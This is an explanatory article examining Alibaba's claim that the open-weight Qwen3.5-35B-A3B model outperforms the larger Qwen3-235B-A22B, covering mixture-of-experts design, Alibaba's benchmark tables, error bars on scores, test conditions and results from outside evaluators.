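# Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that it outperforms the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B

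## The two models and what Alibaba claimed

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it on their own machines. The Qwen team released it on 24 February 2026 and said in a short post that it surpasses two Alibaba models from 2025, each almost seven times as large.

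Those two were Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, a text model, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which also handles images and video. The team credited "better architecture, data quality, and RL", as quoted in gentic.news' *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series*. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The team added that such improvements, and not only larger parameter counts, can move AI forward.

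A model's size largely determines who can run it and how much that costs them. According to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3.5 Medium models offer Sonnet 4.5 performance*, a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. No single card of that kind can hold a model with 235 billion parameters. If the smaller model is better, a lot of work that used to need a server can move to a desktop computer.

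### What the numbers in the names count

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token it does a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters. The last two figures in each Qwen model's name here are its total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (from here on, the 35B model) has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion and uses 22 billion.

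Total parameters set the memory bill, because the machine has to keep all of them at hand. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 35B model takes up about 70 gigabytes and a 235B model about 470. Active parameters largely set the computation. Each one costs roughly a multiplication and an addition per token, so the new model needs about 6 billion operations where the old one needs 44 billion. That makes the 35B model 6.7 times smaller to store and about 7 times cheaper to compute with, token for token. (Long texts add a further cost, for relating each token to the earlier ones, which these figures leave out.)

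The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* reproduces Alibaba's model card, the specification sheet released with the weights. The card lists 40 layers for the 35B model, each with 256 small sub-networks called experts. When a token reaches a layer, a component called the router scores every expert. The layer then runs the token through the eight highest-scoring experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token, and combines the results. The next layer uses its own router to choose again.

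Each expert has about 3.1 million parameters, based on the dimensions in the model card and assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert. The experts across all 40 layers would then account for about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 1.1 billion of those. The rest of the 3 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that every token uses. The idle experts must still stay in memory because the next token may need them.

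A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters on every token. The 35B model has a dense sibling with 27 billion parameters, which takes less storage but needs about nine times as much computation per token. A model can therefore be small in storage or in computation, and the 35B model is small mainly in computation. The older models are also mixtures of experts and activate about the same share of their parameters, around 9 percent. The new model is therefore smaller than the old one in both storage and computation, rather than simply a sparser version of it.

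A token is a slightly different unit in the two generations. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's launch post for the series, reports that the Qwen team enlarged the vocabulary of possible tokens from about 150,000 to 250,000, which makes the encoding of most languages 10 to 60 percent more efficient. The sevenfold saving per token therefore slightly understates the saving per page in those languages.

### Training stages and thinking mode

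Building such a model takes two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text, and in this case images and video as well. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant, and tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Post-training then uses worked examples and reinforcement learning to make it useful. Of the causes in Alibaba's post, data quality mostly concerns pretraining and reinforcement learning mostly concerns post-training. The team chooses the architecture, the layout of the layers, before either stage begins. Alibaba also released a base version of the 35B model, from before post-training, which gives outsiders at least some way to study the stages separately.

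Reinforcement learning has also made thinking mode effective. In this mode, a model writes out a chain of reasoning before its final answer. The 35B model does so by default, and a user who wants a direct reply has to change a setting. Each token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer, so a model that uses a seventh of the computation per token loses its advantage if it writes seven times as many tokens. This is a concern with the Qwen3.5 family. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, tested the models for several days and judged them a clear upgrade on the previous generation, but found that the small ones still tend to overthink.

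### Which 235B model?

The name Qwen3-235B-A22B covers more than one model, and the strength of Alibaba's claim depends on which one the 35B model is compared with. The original came out in April 2025 and had a switch that turned thinking on or off. In July 2025 Alibaba removed the switch and split the model in two, as DeepLearning.AI, an education company that also publishes AI news, describes in *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version reasons first. Both handle text only and carry the suffix 2507, for the year and month.

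| Model | Released | Input | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Text | The original, with a switch for thinking |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | July 2025 | Text | Answers directly |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | Text | Reasons before answering |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 2025 | Text, images, video | The separate vision model |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | Text, images, video | Thinks by default; open weights |
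| Qwen3.5-Flash | February 2026 | Text, images, video | The 35B model as a hosted service |

In its post, the Qwen team wrote only "2507", without specifying the Thinking or Instruct version. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Thinking scored 81.1 percent and Instruct 77.5. The model card labels the older text model only "Qwen3-235B-A22B", but lists its GPQA score as 81.1, so this is probably the Thinking version. That would be the right comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also thinks by default, and a harder model to beat than Instruct.

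Much of the coverage dropped the suffix. For example, *From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5*, a post on the personal blog logdew, says the 35B model outperforms the flagship from ten months earlier, which was the original April model. The model in Alibaba's post was a revised, stronger version, about seven months old.

Qwen3.5-Flash is the version of the 35B model that Alibaba runs on its own servers and sells by the token. It has built-in tools and accepts a million tokens of input by default, while the downloadable model handles 262,144 unless the user extends the limit. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists Flash as a closed-weights model with its own scores. Alibaba describes Flash as "corresponding to" the 35B model, which doesn't quite mean that the weights are identical. A test of Flash is good evidence about the 35B model, though not a direct test of it.

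Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family over about two weeks. Alibaba (2026) opened the series on 16 February with its flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and promised more models in the coming weeks. The 35B model followed on 24 February, together with the dense 27B model and a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Four models with 9 billion parameters or fewer came out on 2 March, according to the release log of Qwen (2026). In December 2026 Alibaba released a successor of the same size as the 35B model, which TechNode covered in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

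### Three claims in one post

Alibaba's short post makes separate claims about scores, causes and size. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The claim about scores is the easiest to check, by giving all the models the same tests under the same conditions. But "surpasses" doesn't specify which tests or by how much, and in Alibaba's own table the older text model is slightly ahead on several coding benchmarks. VentureBeat was more specific than the post and reported that the new model was ahead in categories that include multilingual knowledge and visual reasoning. The comparison is also more demanding than it may seem, because Alibaba's older generation had one 235B model for text and another for images and video. According to the post, a single small model beats the first at text and the second at images and video.

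It is much harder to establish whether architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning produced the gain. The Qwen team changed all three between the generations. It also enlarged the vocabulary, expanded coverage from 119 languages and dialects to 201, and trained the model on images and text together from an early stage. Because all these changes came at once, the finished models' scores can't show how much each one contributed. That requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed, and the post included none.

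The launch post for the flagship gives somewhat more detail. In it, the Qwen team reports that it filtered the training data more strictly and added more multilingual, scientific and reasoning material. It attributes the gains in post-training primarily to a great expansion of reinforcement learning tasks and environments, which it also made harder and more general. All of this concerns the series as a whole or the 397B model, so how far it applies to the 35B model is a matter of inference. The team also says it trained Qwen3.5 on "a significantly larger scale of visual-text tokens" than Qwen3. On data, the later post of 24 February credited only quality, but some of the improvement may well come from scale, with the extra computing spent on training instead of on a bigger model.

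Nobody outside the company can say how much extra went into training the newer model. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed and concludes that Alibaba "shared little information" about how it built the family. The company's 16 February statement gives the size of the training data only as "trillions" of tokens. The Qwen team referred readers to a forthcoming technical report for further results on reinforcement learning. Alibaba also did not disclose the updated data and methods behind the older July 2025 models when it released them. Even if every score in the table is accurate, readers cannot tell how different the two training runs were.

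Alibaba's claim about size is mild: parameter count is not the only way to get better models. A single good example supports that claim, and if the scores hold up, it is true more or less regardless of which cause produced them.

Press reports made the claim stronger. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* took the result as a clear sign that the three causes "matter more than raw model size". VentureBeat wrote of a shift toward "architectural efficiency over raw scale", which also singles out one of the three causes. EqualOcean, a business news site, still attributed the claim to the company but widened it to say that all three new medium-sized models outperform the older flagships.

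The stronger reading has some merit. If the 35B model does score higher, the changes between the two generations more than made up for having 200 billion fewer parameters. But that result compares only one improvement in method with one cut in size. Judging which matters more in general would require measuring the effect of each while holding the other fixed, which can't be done with this pair because both changed at once, in opposite directions. Alibaba also seems to think that size still helps. Eight days before the post, it had released a flagship built on the same new architecture with 397 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as the models that the 35B model was said to surpass, although only 17 billion of them are active on each token.

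## Alibaba's own benchmark tables

The model card on DeepInfra has two tables with the scores behind Alibaba's claim. One covers 37 text tests and the other 45 tests with images or video. Each compares the 35B model with two other Qwen3.5 models, an older Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters, and two models from American companies. The card for the dense 27B Qwen3.5 model has the same two tables, so the Qwen team probably chose the tests for the whole generation rather than for the 35B model.

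The 35B model scores higher than the 235B text model on 20 of the 30 text tests that report scores for both, and higher than the 235B vision model on 37 of 45. Alibaba's introduction to the model card fits these counts rather well. It claims "cross-generational parity with Qwen3" for text and says the new series outperforms earlier models only when referring to Qwen3-VL. This is a more modest claim than "surpasses", the word Alibaba used in the launch post.

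| Category | Tests with both scores | 35B model higher | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | **30** | **20** | **+3.1** |
| Knowledge | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Instruction following | 3 | 3 | +10.8 |
| Long texts | 2 | 1 | +1.4 |
| Science and reasoning | 4 | 3 | +2.7 |
| Coding | 5 | 1 | −2.1 |
| Tool use and planning | 4 | 4 | +10.3 |
| Web search | 0 | – | – |
| Languages | 8 | 7 | +1.8 |
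| **Images and video** | **45** | **37** | **+4.9** |
| Science and puzzles | 9 | 9 | +5.9 |
| General questions | 5 | 4 | +1.2 |
| Reading text and documents | 6 | 5 | +4.3 |
| Spatial tasks | 10 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Video | 7 | 6 | +2.4 |
| Operating a screen | 3 | 3 | +10.1 |
| Image tasks with tools | 2 | 2 | +5.9 |
| Medical images | 3 | 3 | +19.5 |

A plus sign means that the 35B model is ahead. The averages leave out CodeForces, because its scores are ratings in the thousands, and use the score without code tools where the model card gives scores with and without them. The averages mix tests of very different kinds and difficulty, so they are only a rough guide. Four tests of instruction following and tool use (TAU2-Bench, IFBench, BFCL-V4 and MultiChallenge) account for most of the lead in text, and without them the average gap falls from 3.1 points to 1.1.

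### Which versions the columns report

The older text model's GPQA score suggested that it was the Thinking version, and other scores confirm this. Qwen's card for that version lists the same figures on eight tests, including 84.4 on MMLU-Pro, 64.9 on SuperGPQA and 87.8 on IFEval. The original April model scored 82.8, 60.7 and 83.4 on those three.

A few of the older model's figures differ slightly between the two cards. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 74.1 to 75.1 and its CodeForces rating from 2134 to 2146, so Alibaba seems to have retested it on some tasks and used the higher scores. Its score on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions in many languages, fell from 81.0 to 77.9. The new card averages that test over 29 languages, and the earlier average may have covered a different set. The 35B model scored 81.0 on MMLU-ProX, so it would tie with the older model if the old figure were used.

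The vision column also mostly uses scores from the Thinking version. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports the Thinking and Instruct versions of the 235B vision model separately, and 31 of the 45 figures in the new card match Thinking exactly. Two scores for operating a screen come from Instruct, which did slightly better on them. Instruct also did better on some tests where Alibaba used the Thinking score. If the 35B model were compared with the better published score on each test, it would also lose on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images (91.0 against 92.0), and V*, which tests finding small details in large pictures (92.7 against 93.7, both with tools). It would then win on 35 of the 45 tests.

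### Where the 35B model gains in text

The largest gain is on TAU2-Bench, where the 35B model scored 81.2 and the 235B model 58.5. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the model plays a customer-service agent for a shop, an airline or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records with software tools. In the phone-company tasks the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A program then checks whether the fault is gone.

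The 35B model's lead on the other tool-use tests in this group ranges from large to negligible. It leads 67.3 to 54.8 on BFCL-V4, which checks whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs. On DeepPlanning, which requires long plans under many constraints, it leads 22.8 to 17.1. VITA-Bench, a set of simulated errands such as ordering food and booking travel, is practically a tie at 31.9 to 31.6.

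IFBench shows the second-largest gain, with the 35B model scoring 70.2 against the 235B model's 51.7. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced the test in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). It has 58 kinds of requirement that a short program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They wanted it to replace IFEval, an older test with only 25 kinds of requirement, because they found that most models had overfitted to those. On IFEval the 35B model leads by just 91.9 to 87.8. It also leads by 60.0 to 50.2 on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to earlier instructions and facts over a long conversation.

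However, a high IFBench score can come from practice on this kind of task. Pyatkin and colleagues released training requirements along with the test, and they used reinforcement learning on similar requirements to raise the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to about 54 percent. That is higher than the 235B model's score in Alibaba's table, though the scoring rules may not be identical. They published the test in July 2025, the same month Alibaba released the older model. The Qwen team therefore had seven months to prepare the new model for tasks of this type and almost no time to prepare the old one, but whether it did so is not public.

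The remaining gains on text benchmarks are smaller. The 35B model scored 22.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, compared with 18.2 for the 235B model. On HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students, it scored 89.0 to the larger model's 85.1 on the February 2025 problems but was 0.3 points behind on the November problems. On the two long-text tests, it scored higher on LongBench v2 (59.0 against 54.8) and lower on AA-LCR (58.5 against 60.0).

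### Knowledge, coding and the blank cells

The older 235B model leads on three of the four knowledge tests. It scored 64.9 to the 35B model's 63.4 on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 fields. It also leads on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions (92.1 to 90.2), and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad general-knowledge exam (93.8 to 93.3). The 35B model leads on MMLU-Pro, where the questions need more reasoning (85.3 to 84.4).

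Two losses elsewhere in the tables fit this pattern. The only multilingual test that the 35B model loses is INCLUDE, which draws on local exams and often asks about regional matters (79.7 against 81.0). In vision, it loses on SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about pictures (58.3 against 61.3). These tests all require a model to recall facts, and a model with 200 billion fewer parameters has less room to store them. The results don't prove that explanation, but they are what one would expect if better training improves skills more easily than it makes up for having fewer parameters to store facts.

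Coding is the 35B model's weakest category, where it loses four of the five tests that have scores for both models. The 235B model leads on FullStackBench, which covers practical programming in many languages and fields, by 61.1 to 58.1 on the English version and 63.1 to 55.0 on the Chinese version. The Chinese result is the 35B model's largest loss in percentage points in either table. The 235B model also has a higher CodeForces rating, an estimate of skill in programming contests (2146 against 2028), and a slim lead on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems (75.1 against 74.6). The 35B model wins only on OJBench, which has harder contest problems (36.0 against 32.7).

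All five tests use self-contained problems, but much of the current interest in coding models is in longer work on real software. The 35B model scored 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix 500 real problems in existing programs, and 40.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks at a computer's command line. Alibaba lists no score for the 235B model on either test, so its tables can't be used to compare the two models on this kind of work.

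The five web-search tests have no score for the 235B model either. One of them is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, on which the 35B model scored 61.0. Alibaba explains the seven blank cells only as "scores not yet available or not applicable". The older model is open-weight, so Alibaba could presumably have run it.

The missing scores probably don't make the 35B model look better in the overall count, because they are mostly for tasks that take many steps with tools, where it gains most on the tests with both scores. But without them, the card provides no evidence that the 35B model surpasses the 235B text model at repairing software or searching the web. Comparing the 35B model's 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified with an older score from another source would mean comparing results from two different test set-ups.

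### The eight losses in vision

In the vision table, the 35B model scores higher than the larger model on every test of science and puzzles, screen operation, and medical images. Its largest lead is on SLAKE, which has questions about medical scans (78.7 against 54.7). On OSWorld-Verified, where a model carries out tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen, it leads by 54.5 to 38.1. It also leads by 97.0 to 79.5 on VlmsAreBlind, a set of very simple visual questions, such as how many times two lines cross.

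| Lost test | Task | 235B vision model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatialBench | Point to a place described by its position | 69.9 | 63.5 |
| SimpleVQA | Answer factual questions about pictures | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| RefCOCO | Find the object that a phrase describes | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| SUN RGB-D | Locate objects in three dimensions indoors | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| EmbSpatialBench | Judge spatial relations from a robot's viewpoint | 84.3 | 83.1 |
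| CC-OCR | Read text in many kinds of image | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| ODinW-13 | Detect objects in 13 varied image collections | 43.2 | 42.6 |
| MVBench | Follow what changes in short videos | 75.2 | 74.8 |

Five of the eight benchmarks on which the 35B model loses test the ability to locate things. But it leads on ERQA, which tests the kind of reasoning a robot would need (64.8 against 52.5), and on CountBench, which tests counting objects in pictures (97.8 against 93.7). It seems to have improved at reasoning about a scene but not at marking an exact spot in it.

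Alibaba trained the older model extensively to locate objects in images. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the training data included boxes and points from several public collections, including RefCOCO itself, and a separate data set that Alibaba built for locating objects in three dimensions. The company has not disclosed whether the 35B model had as much of this training, so a difference in data could explain these losses as well as a difference in size.

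### Which gaps could be chance

A test is a sample of questions, and another sample on the same subject would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate the size of this effect by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger pool. For a test with *n* questions, each simply right or wrong, and a share *p* of right answers, the standard error of the score is

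√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a score is how much it typically varies by chance. Statisticians usually call a gap between two scores significant when it is at least about twice the gap's standard error, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5 percent of the time.

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, has 198 of them. The 35B model scored 84.2 percent and the 235B model 81.1:

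- 35B model: √(0.842 × 0.158 / 198) = 2.6 points
- 235B model: √(0.811 × 0.189 / 198) = 2.8 points
- Gap, treating the results as independent: √(2.6² + 2.8²) = 3.8 points

The 3.1-point gap, about six questions, is smaller than one standard error, so the two models could easily be equally good on this test. The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point deficit to an 11-point lead for the 35B model.

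Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 198, so Alibaba probably averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the luck in which questions are on the test. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, which uses plausible assumptions about noise, the smallest gap detectable 80 percent of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and still 7.5 points with ten.

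A paired comparison would be sharper. Both models answered the same questions, and some of those are hard for almost any model. A sample with many hard questions lowers both scores, so most of that bad luck cancels out when one subtracts the scores question by question. The calculation above ignores this and counts the luck twice. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across questions, the standard error of the paired gap is

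√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. A correlation of 0.5 would bring the 3.8 points down to 2.7, and the gap of 3.1 would still be well within chance. It would become significant only with a correlation above roughly 0.8. Alibaba's card has averages and no results for single questions, so readers can't calculate the real value from it.

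The large gains, however, are unlikely to be noise. TAU2-Bench has 115 shop tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 phone-company tasks, which gives the gap a standard error of about 4 points. The gap is 22.7 points, more than five times as large. On IFBench, with 300 prompts, the gap of 18.5 points is nearly five standard errors. Simple formulas can understate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. Even if the TAU2-Bench estimate were 60 percent too small, making the true standard error two and a half times as large, the gap would remain significant.

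SuperGPQA has more than 26,000 questions, so the standard error is only about 0.4 points, and the 35B model's 1.5-point deficit is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the model is worse on SuperGPQA is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better on GPQA Diamond, even though the SuperGPQA gap is half the size.

In each table, seven of the gaps between the two models are smaller than one point, too close to mean much. The 35B model wins four of the seven and loses three in both tables. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such results, warns that the same model's score can change between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Without the near-ties, the 35B model has 16 wins and 7 losses in text and 33 wins and 5 losses in vision.

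If the two text models were equally good and a coin toss decided each test, the 35B model would win 20 or more of the 30 tests about 5 percent of the time. On the same assumption, the chance of 37 or more wins in the 45 vision tests is less than 1 in 100,000. The tests overlap in subject, so lopsided counts are somewhat more likely than these figures suggest. By this measure, the evidence for a general lead is much stronger in vision than in text.

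In 30 comparisons between two equally good models, one or two differences will look significant by chance, so single results picked from a large table can mislead. The card also lists six models per table, which makes 15 possible pairs on each test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem by developing ways to compare all the models at once. The gains on TAU2-Bench and IFBench are large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons, but most of the two- or three-point gaps on shorter tests would not.

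### Test conditions

Besides chance, a score depends on the tester's choice of prompt, tools and maximum text length. Alibaba describes some of these choices in footnotes to the tables.

MathVision is a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Alibaba tested its new models with a fixed prompt requesting step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. It ran the other models with and without the boxed-answer format and reported the higher score. This slightly favours the other models, but the 35B model still leads the 235B vision model by 83.9 to 74.6.

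Code tools make a larger difference. For three image tests, the card gives the 35B model two scores, "with CI / without CI", and the older model only one. CI stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run short programs, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists the same V* score for the older model without the mark it uses for tool use, so the 35B model's score without CI is the fairer comparison on that test.

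| Test | 235B vision model | 35B model with code | 35B model without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Bench | 29.8 | 55.5 | 38.0 |
| BabyVision | 22.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| V* | 85.9 | 92.7 | 89.5 |

TIR-Bench contains problems that a model can solve more easily by editing the image, and BabyVision tests basic visual skills that small children have. The 35B model leads on all three benchmarks with or without the code interpreter, but the interpreter accounts for two-thirds of its apparent lead on TIR-Bench.

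According to the footnote on web search, most of the search tests handled excess text by deleting earlier tool results once the total reached a set length, then letting the model carry on. Such choices can matter as much as the model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the American AI company Anthropic, reports a search test with two set-ups, one that only cleared old results and one that also let the model save notes. Saving notes added between 2 and 7 points for the three Anthropic models. Alibaba's deletion rule doesn't affect the comparison with the 235B model, which has no search scores, but it makes the 35B model's search scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

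TAU2-Bench shows the largest gain among the text benchmarks, but its footnote seems inaccurate. Anthropic had found faults in the airline tasks, including policy loopholes that let a model help the customer in ways the grader counted as wrong. Its corrections raised the airline scores of three Claude models by 7 to 18 points. Alibaba writes in the footnote that it applied these corrections for all models. But the Thinking version's card from July 2025, months before the corrections existed, lists 71.9 for retail, 58.0 for airline and 45.6 for telecom. Their average is exactly 58.5, the figure in the new table, so Alibaba seems to have carried over the old score without correcting it.

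If so, the comparison is unfair to the 235B model, but correcting it would not change the result. Adding 7 to 18 points on the airline tasks would raise the 235B model's average by about 2 to 6 points and leave a gap of at least 16. Even a perfect airline score would raise its average only to 72.5, below the 35B model's 81.2.

The 31 vision scores that match the earlier report and the eight identical text scores suggest that Alibaba copied many of the older models' results and ran new tests only on the new models. Its testing software may have changed between the two sets of tests. The older card states that the 235B model answered only the questions without images on Humanity's Last Exam, because it can't process images. The new card repeats the 235B model's score of 18.2 but doesn't state which questions the 35B model answered, so the two models' scores may not cover the same questions.

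Several other results are hard for outsiders to reproduce. Alibaba calculated the CodeForces ratings from its own set of problems. For the WMT24++ translation test, it used a harder subset that it had relabelled and rebalanced, and another AI model graded the translations. Alibaba recommends settings for running the 35B model but doesn't state which settings or output limits produced the scores.

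The card also doesn't discuss contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. Newer models are more exposed to this because older tests have had more time to spread across the web. Careful filtering reduces contamination but doesn't always eliminate it. Anthropic removed the test material it found in its own training data, but missed reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. In one case, its model reached a wrong number in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer, apparently from memory.

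Alibaba made all the models being compared, so its interest in the outcome is less simple than it would be in a comparison with a competitor's model. It had no obvious reason to make its 2025 models look bad, and it published the new model's ten losses in text and eight in vision, which it could have left out. But it chose the tests and did not report how many tokens each model generated to reach its answers. Because all three models are open-weight, other people can run many of the same tests under a single set of conditions.

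## Tests by outside evaluators

Alibaba seems to have tested its old and new models months apart, and not always under the same rules. Two outside organisations have tested both generations. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on quality, speed and price, found that the 35B model clearly outperformed the 235B Thinking model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found almost a tie. Both organisations found that the older model was better at recalling facts, though they differ widely on how much better.

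### The lead at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), published a week before the 35B model came out, gives the 235B Thinking model a score of 29. Dataconomy, which republishes the company's data, lists the 35B model at 37.1 in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* and the 235B Thinking model at 29.5 in *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)*.

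The component scores below are also republished data, taken from Dataconomy's page for the 35B model and from LLMBase's *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507* for the 235B model.

| Test | Task | 235B Thinking | 35B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a phone company's customers | 53.2 | 89.2 | +36.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 79.0 | 84.5 | +5.5 |
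| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 15.0 | 19.7 | +4.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 67.0 | 62.7 | −4.3 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 42.4 | 37.7 | −4.7 |
| **Intelligence Index** | | **29.5** | **37.1** | **+7.6** |

These figures are probably right to within a point or two. Dataconomy dropped the decimal points from the 35B model's GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam scores, and the table restores them. Epoch AI, which also takes its SciCode results from Artificial Analysis, lists 41 percent for the older model, while LLMBase lists 42.4.

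The 35B model also leads on IFBench, where the 235B model scored 51.2, and on Terminal-Bench Hard, where the 235B model scored only 13.6. The Terminal-Bench Hard result partly makes up for the lack of any comparison of the two models on long command-line tasks in Alibaba's tables. The 35B model trails on SciCode, a set of separate programming problems, as it did on most of Alibaba's coding tests.

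The lead on τ²-Bench Telecom is more than six standard errors, calculated as before, and the lead on Humanity's Last Exam is about four. The other three gaps in the table could be due to chance. The standard error of the gap is about 4 points on SciCode, which has 288 scored subproblems, and nearly 7 points on AA-LCR, which has only 100 questions.

Alibaba, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI all scored the new model higher on GPQA, by between 2 and 5.5 points. All three used the same 198 questions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If those questions happened to favor one model, all three results would be affected.

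The phone-company test, τ²-Bench Telecom, has a large influence on the total. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, from *The Batch*'s publisher DeepLearning.AI, describes the index as an average of ten benchmarks. If all ten counted equally, τ²-Bench Telecom would supply 3.6 points of the 7.6-point lead, and the average lead on the other nine tests would be 4.4. The true weights are probably a little different. LLMBase lists a separate coding index of 23.2 for the 235B model, which matches the average of its Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode scores if Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice.

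That test also no longer separates large models from small ones well. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1 percent, shared by JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2. JT-35B-Flash is apparently about the same size as Alibaba's model, while GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters. A small model can evidently learn this kind of customer service almost perfectly. The 36-point gap is a real improvement over the 235B model, but it probably reflects training in tool use more than greater general ability.

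### Scores from later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis often replaces tests that have become too easy, and every replacement shifts the scale. The 35B model's score fell from 37 in early 2026 to 30 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* and 19 by late October, although the model had not changed. Comparing its 19 with the 235B model's old score of 29 therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order.

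The 35B model still leads by 6 points in the October version. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* lists its score as 19, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)* lists the larger model's as 13. By then the company had removed τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, three of the tests on which the 35B model was ahead, and added harder ones that simulate office work.

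However, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)* labels the 19 an estimate, pending a full evaluation, and shows the model's results on only four of the ten tests. One of these is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which the 35B model scored 1 percent. The older figures, from early 2026, are based on more actual testing.

### The near tie at Epoch AI

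Epoch AI tested Qwen3.5-Flash, the hosted version of the 35B model, and scored it at 144 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 143 for an Alibaba model from July 2025. The comparison doesn't name the July model's version, but Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* has the same release date, index score and results on four tests, so the July model is the Thinking version.

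One point is a very small difference on this scale. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. At that rate, one point would mean tasks about 15 percent longer.

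The choice of 235B model makes a much larger difference. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* puts the Instruct version at 138, so Flash leads it by 6 points but leads the Thinking version by only 1.

| Test | Task | 235B Thinking | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 80% | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | 87% | 84% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Game puzzles | 9% | 20% |
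| DTBench | Conceptual reasoning | 80% | 83% |
| LMCA | Conceptual reasoning | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending business | −$11 | $463 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of short facts | 40% | 20% |
| **ECI** | | **143** | **144** |

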